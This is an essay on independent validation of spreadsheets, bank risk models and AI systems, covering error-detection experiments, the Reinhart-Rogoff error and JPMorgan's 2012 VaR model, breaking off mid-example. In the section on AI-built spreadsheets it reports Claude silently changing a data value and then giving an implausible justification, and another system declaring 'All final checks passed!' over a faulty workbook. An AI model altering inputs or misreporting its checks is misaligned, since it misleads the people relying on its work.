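# Independent validation before first use and periodically after: from spreadsheets to AI systems

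## A spreadsheet rule from 2010 and the question it raises for AI

Independent validation is a check of a tool by people who did not build it and do not answer to those who did. Revalidation repeats the check later, at a fixed interval or because something has changed. Some companies apply both to their important spreadsheets, and bank supervisors expect much the same for banks' risk models. In the past few years, AI developers, outside evaluators and legislators have begun to set up comparable checks for AI systems. For spreadsheets, the practice rests on the assumption that a careful checker can find an error and somebody can then correct it. Many AI failures do not fit this assumption, because the system answers well nearly all the time and badly in a small share of cases, and nobody can point to the line responsible. Whether a rule written for spreadsheets can still work for such failures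 depends a good deal on what it requires.

### The rule at the energy company

*A Practical Approach to Managing Spreadsheet Risk in a Global Business* (Lemon and Ferguson, 2010) describes an unnamed global energy company that ran much of its trading, operations and finance on thousands of spreadsheets. Hundreds affected its financial reports and hundreds more supported key operations. After several spreadsheet errors over a few years, senior executives ordered a group-wide repair. The company's control staff wrote a policy for "end user computing applications", the files and small databases that business staff run themselves outside the IT department. Most were Excel workbooks. The policy required every such application to be "independently validated prior to their first use and periodically thereafter". Validators had to check logical integrity by looking for faults in how a spreadsheet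 calculates, such as a formula that differs from its neighbours for no good reason.

Validation was one part of a larger set of controls that began with an inventory, since nobody can validate a file they do not know exists. Staff create and retire spreadsheets almost daily, so the company built an online register where owners entered their own files and managers could see which ones their processes depended on. Design standards for the most significant files called for written documentation, visible calculations, labelled inputs and units, inputs kept separate from calculations and outputs, and locks on cells with critical formulas. Much of this also helps an independent checker understand a file that someone else built.

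Other controls applied between validations. Each file had to contain checks on its inputs and outputs, such as control totals and tests of whether a result was reasonable, and a log of the manual checks. The owner had to record the reason for every functional or structural change, and someone independent had to review the result. The company started with a change log inside each file but did not trust people to keep it up for years, so for the most critical spreadsheets it bought ClusterSeven, a program that monitors files and alerts a reviewer when someone makes certain kinds of change. Files also needed passwords, which the company knew were easy to crack in Excel and useful mainly as a sign that outsiders should keep out. Staff had to archive files periodically under naming conventions so that they could tell versions apart.

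The project then took the most critical files, about 700 financial and 200 operational, through four steps. Reviewers compared each file with the requirements and wrote a repair plan. The project team made the repairs. An independent quality check, which included a series of integrity tests with a spreadsheet analysis tool, was then done to confirm that the file met the requirements and that the repairs had broken nothing. The last step was a meeting with the owner about how to keep the file in order. The cycle took three to five person-days per file on average. For 900 files that makes 2,700 to 4,500 person-days, or roughly twelve to twenty years of work for one person at 220 days a year. Validation in the narrow sense took only part of that time, and Lemon and Ferguson do not say how much. Staff were already using these spreadsheets, so the check required "prior to first use" happened afterward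 for the files that mattered most.

Lemon and Ferguson give no count of errors before or after the project, so the case doesn't show how many errors the regime removed. They also don't say how often the periodic validations took place, who the independent validators were or whom they reported to. Both worked for Protiviti, the consultancy that helped the company with the project, so they had good reason to present it well. The case is still good evidence that a large company can put such a regime in place, and of what doing so costs.

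The spreadsheets very probably contained errors. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (Panko and Ordway, 2008) combines several audits of working spreadsheets, in which auditors found errors in 94% of the files. The studies that counted by formula found errors in 5.2% of formulas. Experiments suggest that individual inspectors are poor at catching such errors.

A spreadsheet does not wear out, so validating it periodically needs a separate justification. *Regulation and the Integrity of Spreadsheets in the Information Supply Chain* (Baxter, 2008) provides one by listing the conditions for a correct output. The builder must have understood the task and written the logic without error. Later inputs must be valid, later users must not corrupt the logic, and if several people work on a file, they must do their steps in the right order. A check before first use can confirm only the first two conditions, because the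 rest depend on how the spreadsheet is used later. Baxter worked for ClusterSeven, which sells monitoring for spreadsheets in use, but the argument does not depend on the product.

*Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) classifies 121 publicly reported incidents from 1995 to 2026. In one, an error in the ventilation design spreadsheet for a children's hospital in Edinburgh went unnoticed for eight years, and the finished building needed £16 million of further work. In another, the organisers of the 2026 Hobart Cup ran the race about 37 metres short. The spreadsheet of starting positions needed an informal correction, and knowledge of it was lost when experienced staff left.

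Organisations time validation differently. Turner (2019), in *Defining and Adopting an EUC Policy*, reports that the British insurer Wesleyan set a yearly review for each application, though the risk rating behind it rests on the users' own answers to a questionnaire, which took about ten minutes per file in the pilots. Ferreira and Visser (2012), in *Governance of Spreadsheets through Spreadsheet Change Reviews*, propose a full review when a file enters the inventory. After that, a colleague reviews every structural change, checking only the changed cells and those connected to them. Butler (2008), in *Risk Assessment For Spreadsheet Developments*, explains that auditors at H M Customs and Excise, then one of Britain's tax authorities, likewise asked for evidence that the owner had tested a spreadsheet thoroughly before use and after each material change. Reviewing a file when it changes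 directs effort to where new errors are most likely to enter. It would not have helped with the Hobart Cup, where the change was in the staff. A file that nobody has touched is checked again only if reviews are also scheduled by date.

### What a checker of spreadsheets looks for

People who study spreadsheets use "validation" in a narrower sense. *A Paradigm for Spreadsheet Engineering Methodologies* (Grossman and Özlük, 2008) distinguishes it from verification. Verification means checking whether the spreadsheet correctly carries out the calculation its builder intended. Validation means checking whether that calculation represents reality well enough for its purpose. A spreadsheet can pass one check and fail the other. By these definitions, much of what the energy company called validation, especially the search for inconsistent formulas, was verification. In the phrase "independent validation",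 the word has to cover both.

In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper reporting that countries with public debt above 90% of GDP had grown by an average of −0.1% a year between 1946 and 2009, far less than other countries. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, could not reproduce the result from the data on Reinhart and Rogoff's website. They asked for the working spreadsheet, received it in April 2013, and found that the averaging formula covered rows 30 to 44 when the data ran to row 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. *Errata* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2013), published within three weeks of the critics' first posting, acknowledged and corrected the error and put its effect on the disputed average at 0.3 percentage points.

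Herndon and colleagues' own figure for the same group was +2.2%, so the range explains only a small part of the gap. Much of the rest came from data Reinhart and Rogoff had left out and from the way they averaged. They calculated a mean for each country and then averaged those means, which gave New Zealand's single year in the group, a year of deep contraction, the same weight as nineteen years of British growth. Averaging this way is a choice about what the number should represent rather than an error in a cell, and Reinhart and Rogoff did not withdraw it. Once both sides had the file, nobody could contest the answer to the verification question, but experts still disagreed about the validation question.

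Research on spreadsheet errors also sorts them by kind. The usual scheme, which Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, restates, has three types for errors that make a final value wrong:

- Mechanical errors are slips of the hand, such as a mistyped number or a click on the wrong cell. People make many of them and catch many of them.
- Logic errors are wrong formulas, either because the builder chose the wrong method or because the formula does not carry out the right one.
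- Omissions are things the model should contain and does not.

Panko treats omissions as especially dangerous, citing an older study by the psychologist Carl Martin Allwood of students solving mathematical problems. Without help, the students noticed 83% of their slips in execution but none of the steps they had skipped. Skipped steps made up 9% of all their errors and 29% of the errors that remained at the end, presumably because a missing number leaves nothing on the page to look odd. A tool that compares formulas with their neighbours has the same weakness. It can flag a total that stops five rows early, but not a cost that the builder never thought of.

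Some harm falls outside the scheme. In 32 of Thorne and Collins's 121 incidents, the failure was of a kind that can occur even when every calculation is correct. In 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom-of-information request with a workbook that had a tab listing the names, ranks and locations of all 10,799 officers and civilian staff. A validator told to test logical integrity could have done so properly and still passed that file.

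A formula fault is in a definite line, cell or setting, where a checker can read it and correct it. Even software can find some of these faults, including the wrong range in Reinhart and Rogoff's workbook. *ExceLint* (2019) presents a program that looks for formulas that don't match those around them. When run on the workbook, it flagged the fault in both places where it occurred, but it misidentified which formulas were wrong. Four formulas in a row disagreed with sixteen others, and the program marked the four as suspected errors because there were fewer of them, though the sixteen were wrong. A person had to decide which group was right, but knew exactly where to look.

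*When, why and how to test spreadsheets* (Pryor, 2008) distinguishes reviewing a spreadsheet from testing it. In a review, the checker reads the formulas and looks for errors. In a test, the checker runs the spreadsheet on known inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Pryor recommends doing both because neither is likely to find every error, and notes that a few successful tests do not guarantee correct results for all possible inputs. Anyone who has a spreadsheet can do both, but a checker mostly cannot review the central part of a modern AI system by reading it.

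### Faults without an address

A language model is a program that continues text, and it is the core of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It consists mainly of an enormous set of numbers called weights, which are set by an automatic procedure called training rather than written by programmers. Training starts with random weights and has the model predict the next word or word fragment in vast quantities of text. The procedure measures how far off each prediction was and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved it. After a very large number of these steps, the model predicts text well. Further training on sample conversations and graded answers turns it into an assistant.

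When someone asks the model a question, it computes a probability for every fragment of text that could come next. Software draws one fragment at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next fragment. This process, called sampling, means the same question can get different answers on different days. An operator can switch off the randomness and always take the most likely fragment. This makes the answer to a given wording repeatable, but rewording the question may still change the answer.

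The model's weights contain no line that states the correct dose of a drug, so there is no line to correct when the model gives the wrong dose. The fault is statistical, meaning that the model tends to fail on some share of inputs. Researchers can trace certain behaviours to parts of a network and sometimes alter them, but nobody can yet read a large model from end to end as an auditor reads a workbook.

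But an assistant is more than its model. Ordinary code joins the user's question to the operator's instructions, fetches documents, draws the fragments, filters the answers and controls which other programs the model may use. Any of this code can have formula faults. For example, a filter may inspect the wrong field, or a conversion from micrograms to milligrams may divide by 100 instead of 1,000. A checker with access to the code can find such a line, and a programmer can fix it. Without that access, it is hard to tell these faults from the model's own, because a bad line that runs only for some requests will spoil only some answers. One kind of fault can also become the other. When a language model writes a spreadsheet formula, it has some probability of getting it wrong. Once the wrong formula is in a cell, it is an ordinary formula fault, and it may be wrong everywhere people reuse it,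 as Thorne and Collins warn.

The first of two invented examples from the same hospital is a spreadsheet of the pharmacy's monthly spending. The total adds up rows 2 to 40, but the entries run to row 41, so every time the file recalculates, the total is short by exactly the amount in row 41. A checker who clicks on the total can read the range and see which row it misses. Changing 40 to 41 removes the fault completely, and anyone can confirm this by adding up the column. The total will be wrong again if somebody adds a row 42 below the range, which is a good reason for revalidation.

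The wards use an AI assistant that answers questions about doses, and it gives a wrong dose once in 2,000 answers. At 10,000 answers a day, the wards receive about five wrong doses daily. A checker who reviews 100 answers has a 95% chance of finding no wrong doses, and one who reviews 1,000 still has a 61% chance. If a wrong dose does turn up, the checker learns that the fault exists but little about how common it is or what causes it.

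Repairing an AI assistant also differs from repairing a spreadsheet. The developer can train the model further, add an instruction, or stop the assistant from answering questions about doses. More training may lower this error rate but raise another that nobody is measuring. The developer can also add ordinary code that compares each answer with a table of maximum doses. A checker can read that code and table, but they will not catch a dose that is too low. To learn whether the repair worked, someone must draw a new, larger sample of answers, since failures should now be rarer.

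"Once in 2,000" is also incomplete without a description of the inputs tested. A failure rate is the share of uses, sampled from a stated set of inputs, in which the system does the wrong thing. If the sample consisted of questions about adults, the figure is a poor guide for the children's ward.

Spreadsheet research measures errors made in building a spreadsheet, whereas the assistant's rate measures failures in use. People who build spreadsheets make an error in roughly 1 to 5% of cells, according to the literature that Thorne and Collins review. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) gives the standard finding that errors are rare cell by cell, but a large spreadsheet very probably has at least one wrong bottom-line value. If a result depends on a chain of 50 cells and errors are independent, the chance that at least one cell is wrong is 39% at a 1% error rate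 (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and 92% at a 5% rate. Once the pharmacy's range is wrong, it stays wrong in every recalculation, and one competent check can expose it. The assistant's risk of failure arises again with each answer.

The difference also affects the decision. Nobody would argue for leaving row 41 out of the total, but a hospital might reasonably keep an assistant that errs once in 2,000 answers if the staff it supports err more often without it. Somebody therefore has to decide, preferably before the test, what error rate is too high and who acts when the system exceeds it.

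A rule of independent validation can therefore require a great deal or almost nothing, depending on what the checker can see, when the check happens and what follows from a finding, all of which its wording may leave open. Herndon and colleagues made no progress with the public data and found the bad range once they had the working file. Similarly, the outside evaluator of an AI model may get only its answers, or may also get its weights, training records and surrounding code. The check may happen before anyone relies on the tool, after a change, on a fixed date, or after people have relied on the tool for some time, as with the energy company's 900 files. Under Ferreira and Visser's scheme, a spreadsheet that a colleague will not approve goes to an outside evaluation, which can clear it, send it back for improvement or have it rebuilt. At Wesleyan, the department that owned a badly rated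 spreadsheet decided what to do about it. Lemon and Ferguson do not record whether the energy company ever stopped using a file because it had failed.

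## How many planted spreadsheet errors inspectors find

When validators check an ordinary workbook, nobody knows how many errors they missed. Researchers therefore run planted-fault experiments, in which they put a known number of errors into a spreadsheet, ask people to look for them, and count how many they find. The results have changed little since the early 1990s. One person working alone usually finds somewhat more than half of the errors.

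### One inspector

In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance*, Galletta, Abraham and colleagues (1993) gave 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students six small spreadsheets, each with up to two planted errors. The errors were simple and conspicuous, and participants found about 55% of them. Knowledge of accounting and skill with spreadsheets each helped overall, and participants with both kinds of expertise found the most errors in the least time. However, spreadsheet experts found no more of the formula errors than novices did, although they worked faster.

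In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (1996), Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues tested whether the way a spreadsheet is shown affects how well people find errors in it. They planted eight errors in a one-page sheet and gave it to 113 MBA students, on paper or on screen, with or without the formulas visible. The students found about half of the errors. Those with paper found more but took longer, and those who could see the formulas did no better than the rest. Access to the working file was decisive for Herndon and colleagues, but it may not help other inspectors much.

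Most of these participants were students, which is a reason to doubt the figures. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008) compared 34 accounting and finance students with 13 professionals, mainly accountants, on a three-sheet workbook with 42 planted errors. The professionals corrected 72% of the errors and the students 58%. For formula errors, the rates were 79% and 63%, which contradicts the 1993 finding about experts. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the earlier experiment may have misjudged expertise because it relied on people's own reports of it. Thirteen is a small group, but experience probably helps somewhat.

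Bishop and McDaid also recorded which cells each person selected and for how long. The share of cells a person had looked at accounted for about 64% of the variation in errors corrected, but people still missed some errors in cells they had looked at. One formula compared a total with a limit of 7,000 when the instructions on the sheet gave 70,000. Nearly all the professionals visited that cell exactly twice, but only five of the 13 corrected it. The students did better on this error, perhaps because the professionals understood the formula at a glance and didn't read the number.

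Across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, Panko puts the average detection rate at 60%.

### Three inspectors and one list

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 undergraduates inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in 20 groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups 83%. The groups did better only because they combined what their members had already found; the group phase "never found new errors". One group dropped an error that a member had found alone.

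Bishop and McDaid got nearly the same figure by simulating groups. They took every possible trio of their students and counted an error as corrected if at least one of the three had corrected it. On average, the trios corrected 81% of the errors, against 58% for one student. Simulated groups involve no discussion, so this supports Panko's explanation, although the two studies used different spreadsheets and students.

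Pooling works because people overlook different errors, but they also miss many of the same ones. If every inspector had the same 63% chance of finding each error, three of them would together find 95% (1 − 0.37³). Panko's groups fell well short of that because some errors are hard for everybody. Suppose 95% of people catch each error in one half of a set and only 31% catch each error in the other half. One person then finds 63% on average and three people find 84%, which is close to what happened. Most of the gain comes from the hard half, where the share found rises from 31% to 67%. Panko likewise saw the largest benefit on the errors that individuals found hardest.

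A company that wants the benefit of three inspectors can therefore have them work separately and merge their lists. A meeting may still help them decide how to repair the errors, but these experiments did not test that. In Bishop and McDaid's workbook, one formula referred to the wrong cell on another sheet. Five of the 13 professionals corrected it, and six noticed a problem but changed the formula to something else that was also wrong.

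### What auditing software misses

Auditing software such as ExceLint flags suspicious cells for a person to examine. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) reviews two earlier tests of such programs with planted errors. In the first, Nixon and O'Hara planted 17 errors in a version of a real company spreadsheet. Four programs scored between 27% and 84%, so the better ones did at least as well as a typical human inspector. In the second, Warren Anderson compared 11 programs with 65 experienced spreadsheet users on 15 planted errors. People found 37% on average and the programs 27%, but the two were good at different things.

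| Planted error in Anderson's test | Found by people | Found by software |
|---|---|---|
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
| Range too short | 52% | 55% |
| Faulty lookup formula | 6% | 9% |
| Mistyped number in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Sum takes in extra cells | 57% | 9% |

A number stored as text looks like any other number on the screen, but a program can instantly check every cell for this error. A mistyped number is still a number, so only someone who knows the correct value can recognize the mistake.

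Planted errors may differ from real ones, because the person planting them chooses errors that come to mind and are easy to define. Aurigemma and Panko therefore used 44 spreadsheets in which students had made 97 errors unintentionally while projecting a company's income for two years. Other students then inspected one spreadsheet each and found 54 of the errors, or 56%. That is about the rate for planted errors, so tests with planted errors seem to give a fair estimate of how well human inspectors find real ones.

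The software did far worse. Five students, who knew where the errors were, ran two checking programs on the files and judged whether the programs had usefully flagged each error. They recorded five useful flags out of 970 opportunities, which Aurigemma and Panko report as 0.52%. This figure somewhat understates the programs' performance, because it counts the same output five times and all five flags came from one student. But even by that student's judgment, the programs caught only five of the 97 errors.

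This is probably because 84% of the errors were planning errors, in which the builder had the wrong idea before typing anything. The resulting formula may be tidy and match its neighbours. Inspectors found 48% of the planning errors, compared with 69% of the errors made in carrying out a correct plan.

By contrast, when Powell, Baker and Lawson inspected 50 working business spreadsheets, software found roughly four-fifths of the errors they identified. Much of that share came from maps of the spreadsheet's structure, a feature that Aurigemma and Panko did not test. However, the inspectors spent an average of only 3.25 hours per file and did not talk to the builders, so they may have missed many planning errors. Leaving those out of the total would make the software's share look larger than it was.

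### Running the spreadsheet on random inputs

Pryor also recommends running a spreadsheet on known inputs, but the checker has to know the correct output. Panko's *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) calls this the most serious obstacle to the method, because often the only way to calculate the correct output is to build a second spreadsheet, which may also be wrong.

Testing how the output responds to changes in the inputs can reveal some errors. *Identification of logical errors through Monte Carlo simulation* (Emmett and Goldman, 2010) describes how to do this with software that replaces uncertain inputs with random values and recalculates the sheet many times. An output that never varies suggests that someone has typed a number over a formula. A balance that should stop at zero but goes negative suggests a missing condition. In the paper's worked example, a project's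 value depended much less on first-year sales than expected, because a formula contained the first-year figure itself instead of a reference to the input cell. Such a sheet may give the right answer for years, until the sales figure changes.

Simulation can expose an error in a formula that nobody has looked at closely, and it requires only a rough idea of how the business works. It doesn't help with omissions. Emmett and Goldman worked for the company that sold the simulation software, and they don't report how many errors the method finds.

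### The errors that remain

Detection rates are of little use for judging a particular spreadsheet without the rate at which people make errors. In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko (2008) estimates that people get 95% to 98% of formulas right. At 98%, a sheet with 100 separately written formulas contains two wrong ones on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%.

If an inspection finds 60% of the errors and somebody corrects those, the error rate falls from 2% to 0.8%. The chance that at least one error remains is then 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. If three people pool their findings and catch 80%, the rate falls to 0.4% and the chance to about 33%. To get the chance down to 5%, the inspectors would have to find more than 97% of the errors, far above the average in any of these experiments.

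Increasing the size of a spreadsheet quickly offsets these gains. A sheet with 500 formulas that has been through the inspection that finds 80% of errors is about as likely to contain an error as an uninspected sheet with 100 formulas.

A report of no errors is also weaker evidence that a spreadsheet is correct than it seems. If an inspector who catches 60% of errors finds none in the 100-formula sheet, the chance that the sheet contains at least one falls only from 87% to 56%.

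All of this assumes that one error does not make another more or less likely, and that missing one error does not affect the chance of missing the next. Neither is quite true, because a hurried builder makes several errors, one misunderstanding can spoil a whole block of formulas, and a tired inspector overlooks more of everything. For the same average rates, this clustering leaves more sheets free of errors and puts more errors in the rest. It also makes a clean report more informative, because a clean report then suggests that the builder was careful. All of this also assumes that every repair is correct, which Bishop and McDaid's results contradict.

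A second inspection finds a smaller share of errors than the first, because those left are mostly hard to find. It would lower the 55% to 27% only if it again found 60%.

Omissions are the hardest errors to find. In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko's rough estimates of detection rates are 85% to 99% for slips, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas, and close to zero for errors in the overall model, including omissions. Anderson's participants found a variable missing from a formula 58% of the time, but they had the rest of the formula to compare against. Omissions made up 31% of the errors people made in one experiment that Panko cites. At that share, if inspectors found all the errors in the 100-formula sheet except omissions, the chance of a remaining error would still be 46%.

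The spreadsheets in these experiments were also small. Panko cites a census of 65,806 files at two organisations that averaged over 4,000 formulas each, many of them copies. Aurigemma and Panko note that software inspectors miss many more errors when they read faster than about 100 to 200 lines an hour. At that speed, one person would need 20 to 40 hours to read 4,000 formulas. Volunteers asked to hunt for errors for half an hour are also probably more suspicious than a colleague on the third day of a routine review.

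### Language models as checkers

Researchers have begun to give language models similar tests. In *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, Thorne (2025) gave 20 models a simple profit-and-loss sheet with 12 planted errors, including some misspelled headings. The models found 67% of the errors on average, so a typical model did about as well as a person. The lowest score was two errors, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12.

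Thorne's second test was shorter but harder. It had four logic errors in triangle-classification formulas that used names instead of cell addresses. No model detected that the formulas for the shortest and middle sides returned the wrong sides. The best score was three out of eight points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored one.

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) is closer to real work. Financial experts planted errors in 100 business workbooks, which averaged 21 worksheets each, and the models were not told the location or type of the errors. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, corrected 50% of the cells that needed changing and returned only 12% of the workbooks entirely correct. It corrected 87% of the affected cells when the planted error was a wrong sign, but only 18% when formulas displayed an error message. Error messages are easy to notice but can be hard to trace to their source. These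 figures are not directly comparable with the human rates, because one error can spoil hundreds of cells and a workbook failed if a single cell differed from the answer. The test also includes no score for human inspectors.

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested newer models than *SpreadsheetBench 2* did, using 70 questions about whole workbooks. Gemini 4 Argon came first, meeting every requirement in 38.3% of attempts, 28 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also in *SpreadsheetBench 2*. Current models are therefore probably better checkers than the June figures suggest. But in all four failures that Garre and colleagues examined closely, the answer omitted evidence that was in the file, and a checker has to be complete. The questions were based on work that AI had already failed at, so the scores are lower than they would be on ordinary requests.

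Pooling findings seems to help language models as it helps people. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), models looked for faults in a set of data-analysis tasks that experts had already revised. The best single model identified 13 of 24 known issues (54%), and five models together identified 20 (83%). The comparison with people is inexact because the models checked data-analysis tasks rather than spreadsheets, and there were five checkers rather than three.

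The best models have found a higher share of planted errors in small sheets than human inspectors usually do, but nobody has shown that they do so in large workbooks. A company could reasonably use several models alongside its human inspectors, as long as someone examines what the models flag.

AI models increasingly build the spreadsheets too, which changes the kinds of errors there are to find. For *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis* (2026), Grossman and Hsu had Claude build spreadsheet models for five business problems with known answers. Haiku, the lightest of the three Claude models they used, sometimes made glaring errors. Sonnet and Opus wrote correct formulas, but in one case Opus changed a data value. The effect was tiny, and when asked about it, Claude gave a technical reason that Grossman, an expert in the technique, did not believe.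 Reading the formulas would not have exposed the change, so a checker had to compare the inputs with the original document.

*MBABench-2.0* (2026) has a larger sample of faulty financial models built by AI. Among the strongest group of systems, misreading the task or poor professional judgment caused 85% of the failures, and errors in building or delivering the workbook caused 13%. Similarly, planning errors made up 84% of the errors by Aurigemma and Panko's students, and these are the hardest errors for inspectors and auditing software to find. As AI makes fewer slips, the average remaining error may become harder to catch.

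When an AI system builds a spreadsheet, its own check does not replace an independent one. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), the system Step 3.7 Flash repaired two errors it detected, printed "All final checks passed!" and delivered a workbook with 14 Excel errors.

### What a check before first use buys

Human builders are not good judges of their own work either. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) reports an experiment in which developers estimated the chance that they had made an error. The median estimate was 10%, but 86% of them had made one. This is a good reason to have someone else check a spreadsheet before anyone relies on it, although the inspection experiments did not compare outsiders with builders checking their own sheets.

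One independent inspection of a spreadsheet whose formulas are all readable should remove a little over half of the errors, and three separate inspections about four-fifths. Inspection is well worth doing when an error could be expensive, but it does not justify treating the file as correct. In a large workbook, the chance that at least one error remains may hardly change.

Better results take more work than most companies put in. In Panko's experience, a commercial inspection takes a team of three to five people about 50 hours each, or 150 to 250 hours in all. The energy company's whole cycle of review, repair and quality check took three to five person-days per file, roughly a sixth of that, though its files may have been simpler. The US Army Corps of Engineers adopted longer inspections after opponents in legal disputes found errors in its planning models. Subject experts, who are the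 most likely to notice a missing cost, and software experts now inspect each new model together, which takes a few hundred hours.

Aurigemma and Panko mention that the overlap between separate inspections can also be used to estimate how many errors everyone missed. Suppose one inspector finds six errors and another finds five, and three are the same. The second inspector caught half of the first one's six, so the second's five errors are probably about half of the total, which would be ten. Together the two have found eight, so about two remain. The true number is probably higher, because both inspectors tend to miss the same hard errors and neither may notice an omission. Even so, an owner deciding whether to use the file learns more from "eight found, at least two probably left" than from hearing only that it has been validated.

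## JPMorgan's 2012 risk spreadsheet and the bank rules on validation

American bank supervisors were asking for independent validation ten years before Lemon and Ferguson described the energy company's policy. Banks use models to estimate things they cannot observe directly, such as how many borrowers will default or how much a portfolio could lose tomorrow, and many of these models run in spreadsheets. The supervisors' rules were in force in January 2012, when reviewers at JPMorgan approved a new risk model. The bank later found a wrong formula in the model's spreadsheets, and the portfolio the model measured lost about $6 billion that year. In April 2026 the supervisors replaced the rules with looser ones that exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic and generative AI.

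### What the supervisors asked for

In May 2000 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, sent them a bulletin on checking models. The bulletin, *Risk Modeling* (2000), describes a best practice in which an independent unit or outside reviewer documents its tests, and its reasons for finding the model valid, before the model goes into use. Internal audit then makes sure that nobody uses a model without that approval. At small banks that could not afford independent reviewers, senior managers had to approve the most important models themselves.

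For spreadsheets, the bulletin recommended that a second person build the same model separately and that the results be compared. The OCC considered this inexpensive, because most spreadsheet models are simple, and thought two builders were very unlikely to make exactly the same mistakes. If the two spreadsheets contain different errors, their results will differ and somebody will investigate, so the comparison can help even when, as Panko objected, the second spreadsheet is wrong too. It fails when both builders start from the same misunderstanding. Where rebuilding was too expensive, a specialist could proofread the code line by line, which the OCC thought might find most of the errors but was "not foolproof". The inspection experiments, in which one person finds somewhat more than half of the errors, support this.

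The OCC also warned that people might alter a model to lower its risk estimate. Modest changes in the assumptions about volatility, meaning how much prices or rates move, can greatly reduce the estimate, and senior managers will rarely understand why. A trading desk can use such a change to hide that it has exceeded its limits. Best practice was therefore to document every change and submit it for independent review.

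In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve replaced the bulletin with joint guidance, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It divided validation into three parts. The first is evaluating conceptual soundness. A validator asks whether the model's theory, assumptions and data suit its purpose, for example whether a model of loan defaults built on mortgages makes sense for credit cards. The second is ongoing monitoring, in which staff check, once the bank uses the model, that the code and data feeds still work as designed and that customers and markets haven't changed so much that the model needs adjusting. The third is outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what happened. If the model predicted that 2% of borrowers would default and 5% did, something is probably wrong, even if the cause isn't yet known.

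The guidance asked banks to review each model at least once a year and called it good practice to repeat the full validation at a fixed interval. A bank that followed it therefore did much the same as the energy company, whose validators looked for faults in the file. The bank's validators also had to do outcomes analysis, which meant comparing the model's results with what actually happened.

SR 11-7 was based on effective challenge, which means critical analysis by informed, objective people who can get the model changed. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new guidance, lists the conditions for this as incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on approving the model, lacks competence if they don't understand the product, and lacks influence if the traders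 can ignore their objections. SR 11-7 therefore gave detailed guidance on separate reporting lines, pay, and the reviewers' authority to challenge developers.

### How JPMorgan approved the new model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios, run from London, held credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. Its positions became so large that other traders called the man behind them the "London Whale". In January 2013, JPMorgan's management task force reported on what had happened, and that March the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a much harsher report.

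The bank measured the portfolio's risk with value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in twenty if markets behave as they have recently. According to the task force, one of the traders responsible for the portfolio thought the existing model was too conservative and asked a quantitative specialist in London to develop a new one. The new model also had to comply with new international capital rules. The specialist had never built a VaR model, and he asked for more support than he got. He reported to a trader, so the people whose risk the model would measure directed the person who built it.

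In January 2012 the portfolio's growth helped push the whole bank's VaR above its $125 million limit. Senior managers temporarily raised the limit to $140 million, expecting the new model to bring VaR down by the end of the month. On 23 January the trader the specialist reported to emailed him to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation", according to the task force report, as quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried as a result.

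Those reviewers belonged to the Model Review Group, which was independent of the Chief Investment Office. They examined the method and agreed with the office that it suited this portfolio better than the model used by JPMorgan's investment bank. They also back-tested it by comparing VaR with actual daily gains and losses, but only for some of the trading days in a two-month period. A fuller test would have covered 264 trading days. The specialist told the group that the office lacked the data on past positions needed for that test, and the group accepted the answer.

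The reviewers did notice that someone had to run the model by hand, through what Business Insider quotes the task force as calling "a process of copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another". The group considered this error-prone but approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the calculation, and trusted that it could do so quickly. According to the task force, nobody followed up. *The Importance of Excel* (2013), a blog essay on the task force report, points out that the group discovered only after the losses that the office had not automated the model.

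When the new model took effect in late January, the Chief Investment Office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to the Senate subcommittee. The change brought the bank back under its limit, even though it had not sold anything.

The OCC's bulletin had recommended comparing a new model with existing ones. In this case, the new model's risk estimate was half the old one. The trader had said from the beginning that the old estimate was too high, so the gap looked like the improvement he had asked for. The bulletin had warned that when two models differ in theory or inputs, the validator has to judge whether a discrepancy is legitimate or an error, which is harder to do when everyone wants the lower number.

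### Dividing by the sum

In May 2012, as losses mounted, the bank went back to the old model and examined the new one more closely. The new model used day-to-day relative changes in hazard rates, which are probabilities of default inferred from market prices, and in estimates of how strongly defaults are correlated. The specialist had intended to divide the difference between the new and old rates by their average, but the spreadsheet "divided by their sum instead of their average", according to the task force quoted in *The Importance of Excel*.

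The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the wrong formula exactly halves every change. Suppose a rate starts at 100 and moves on each of the next four days:

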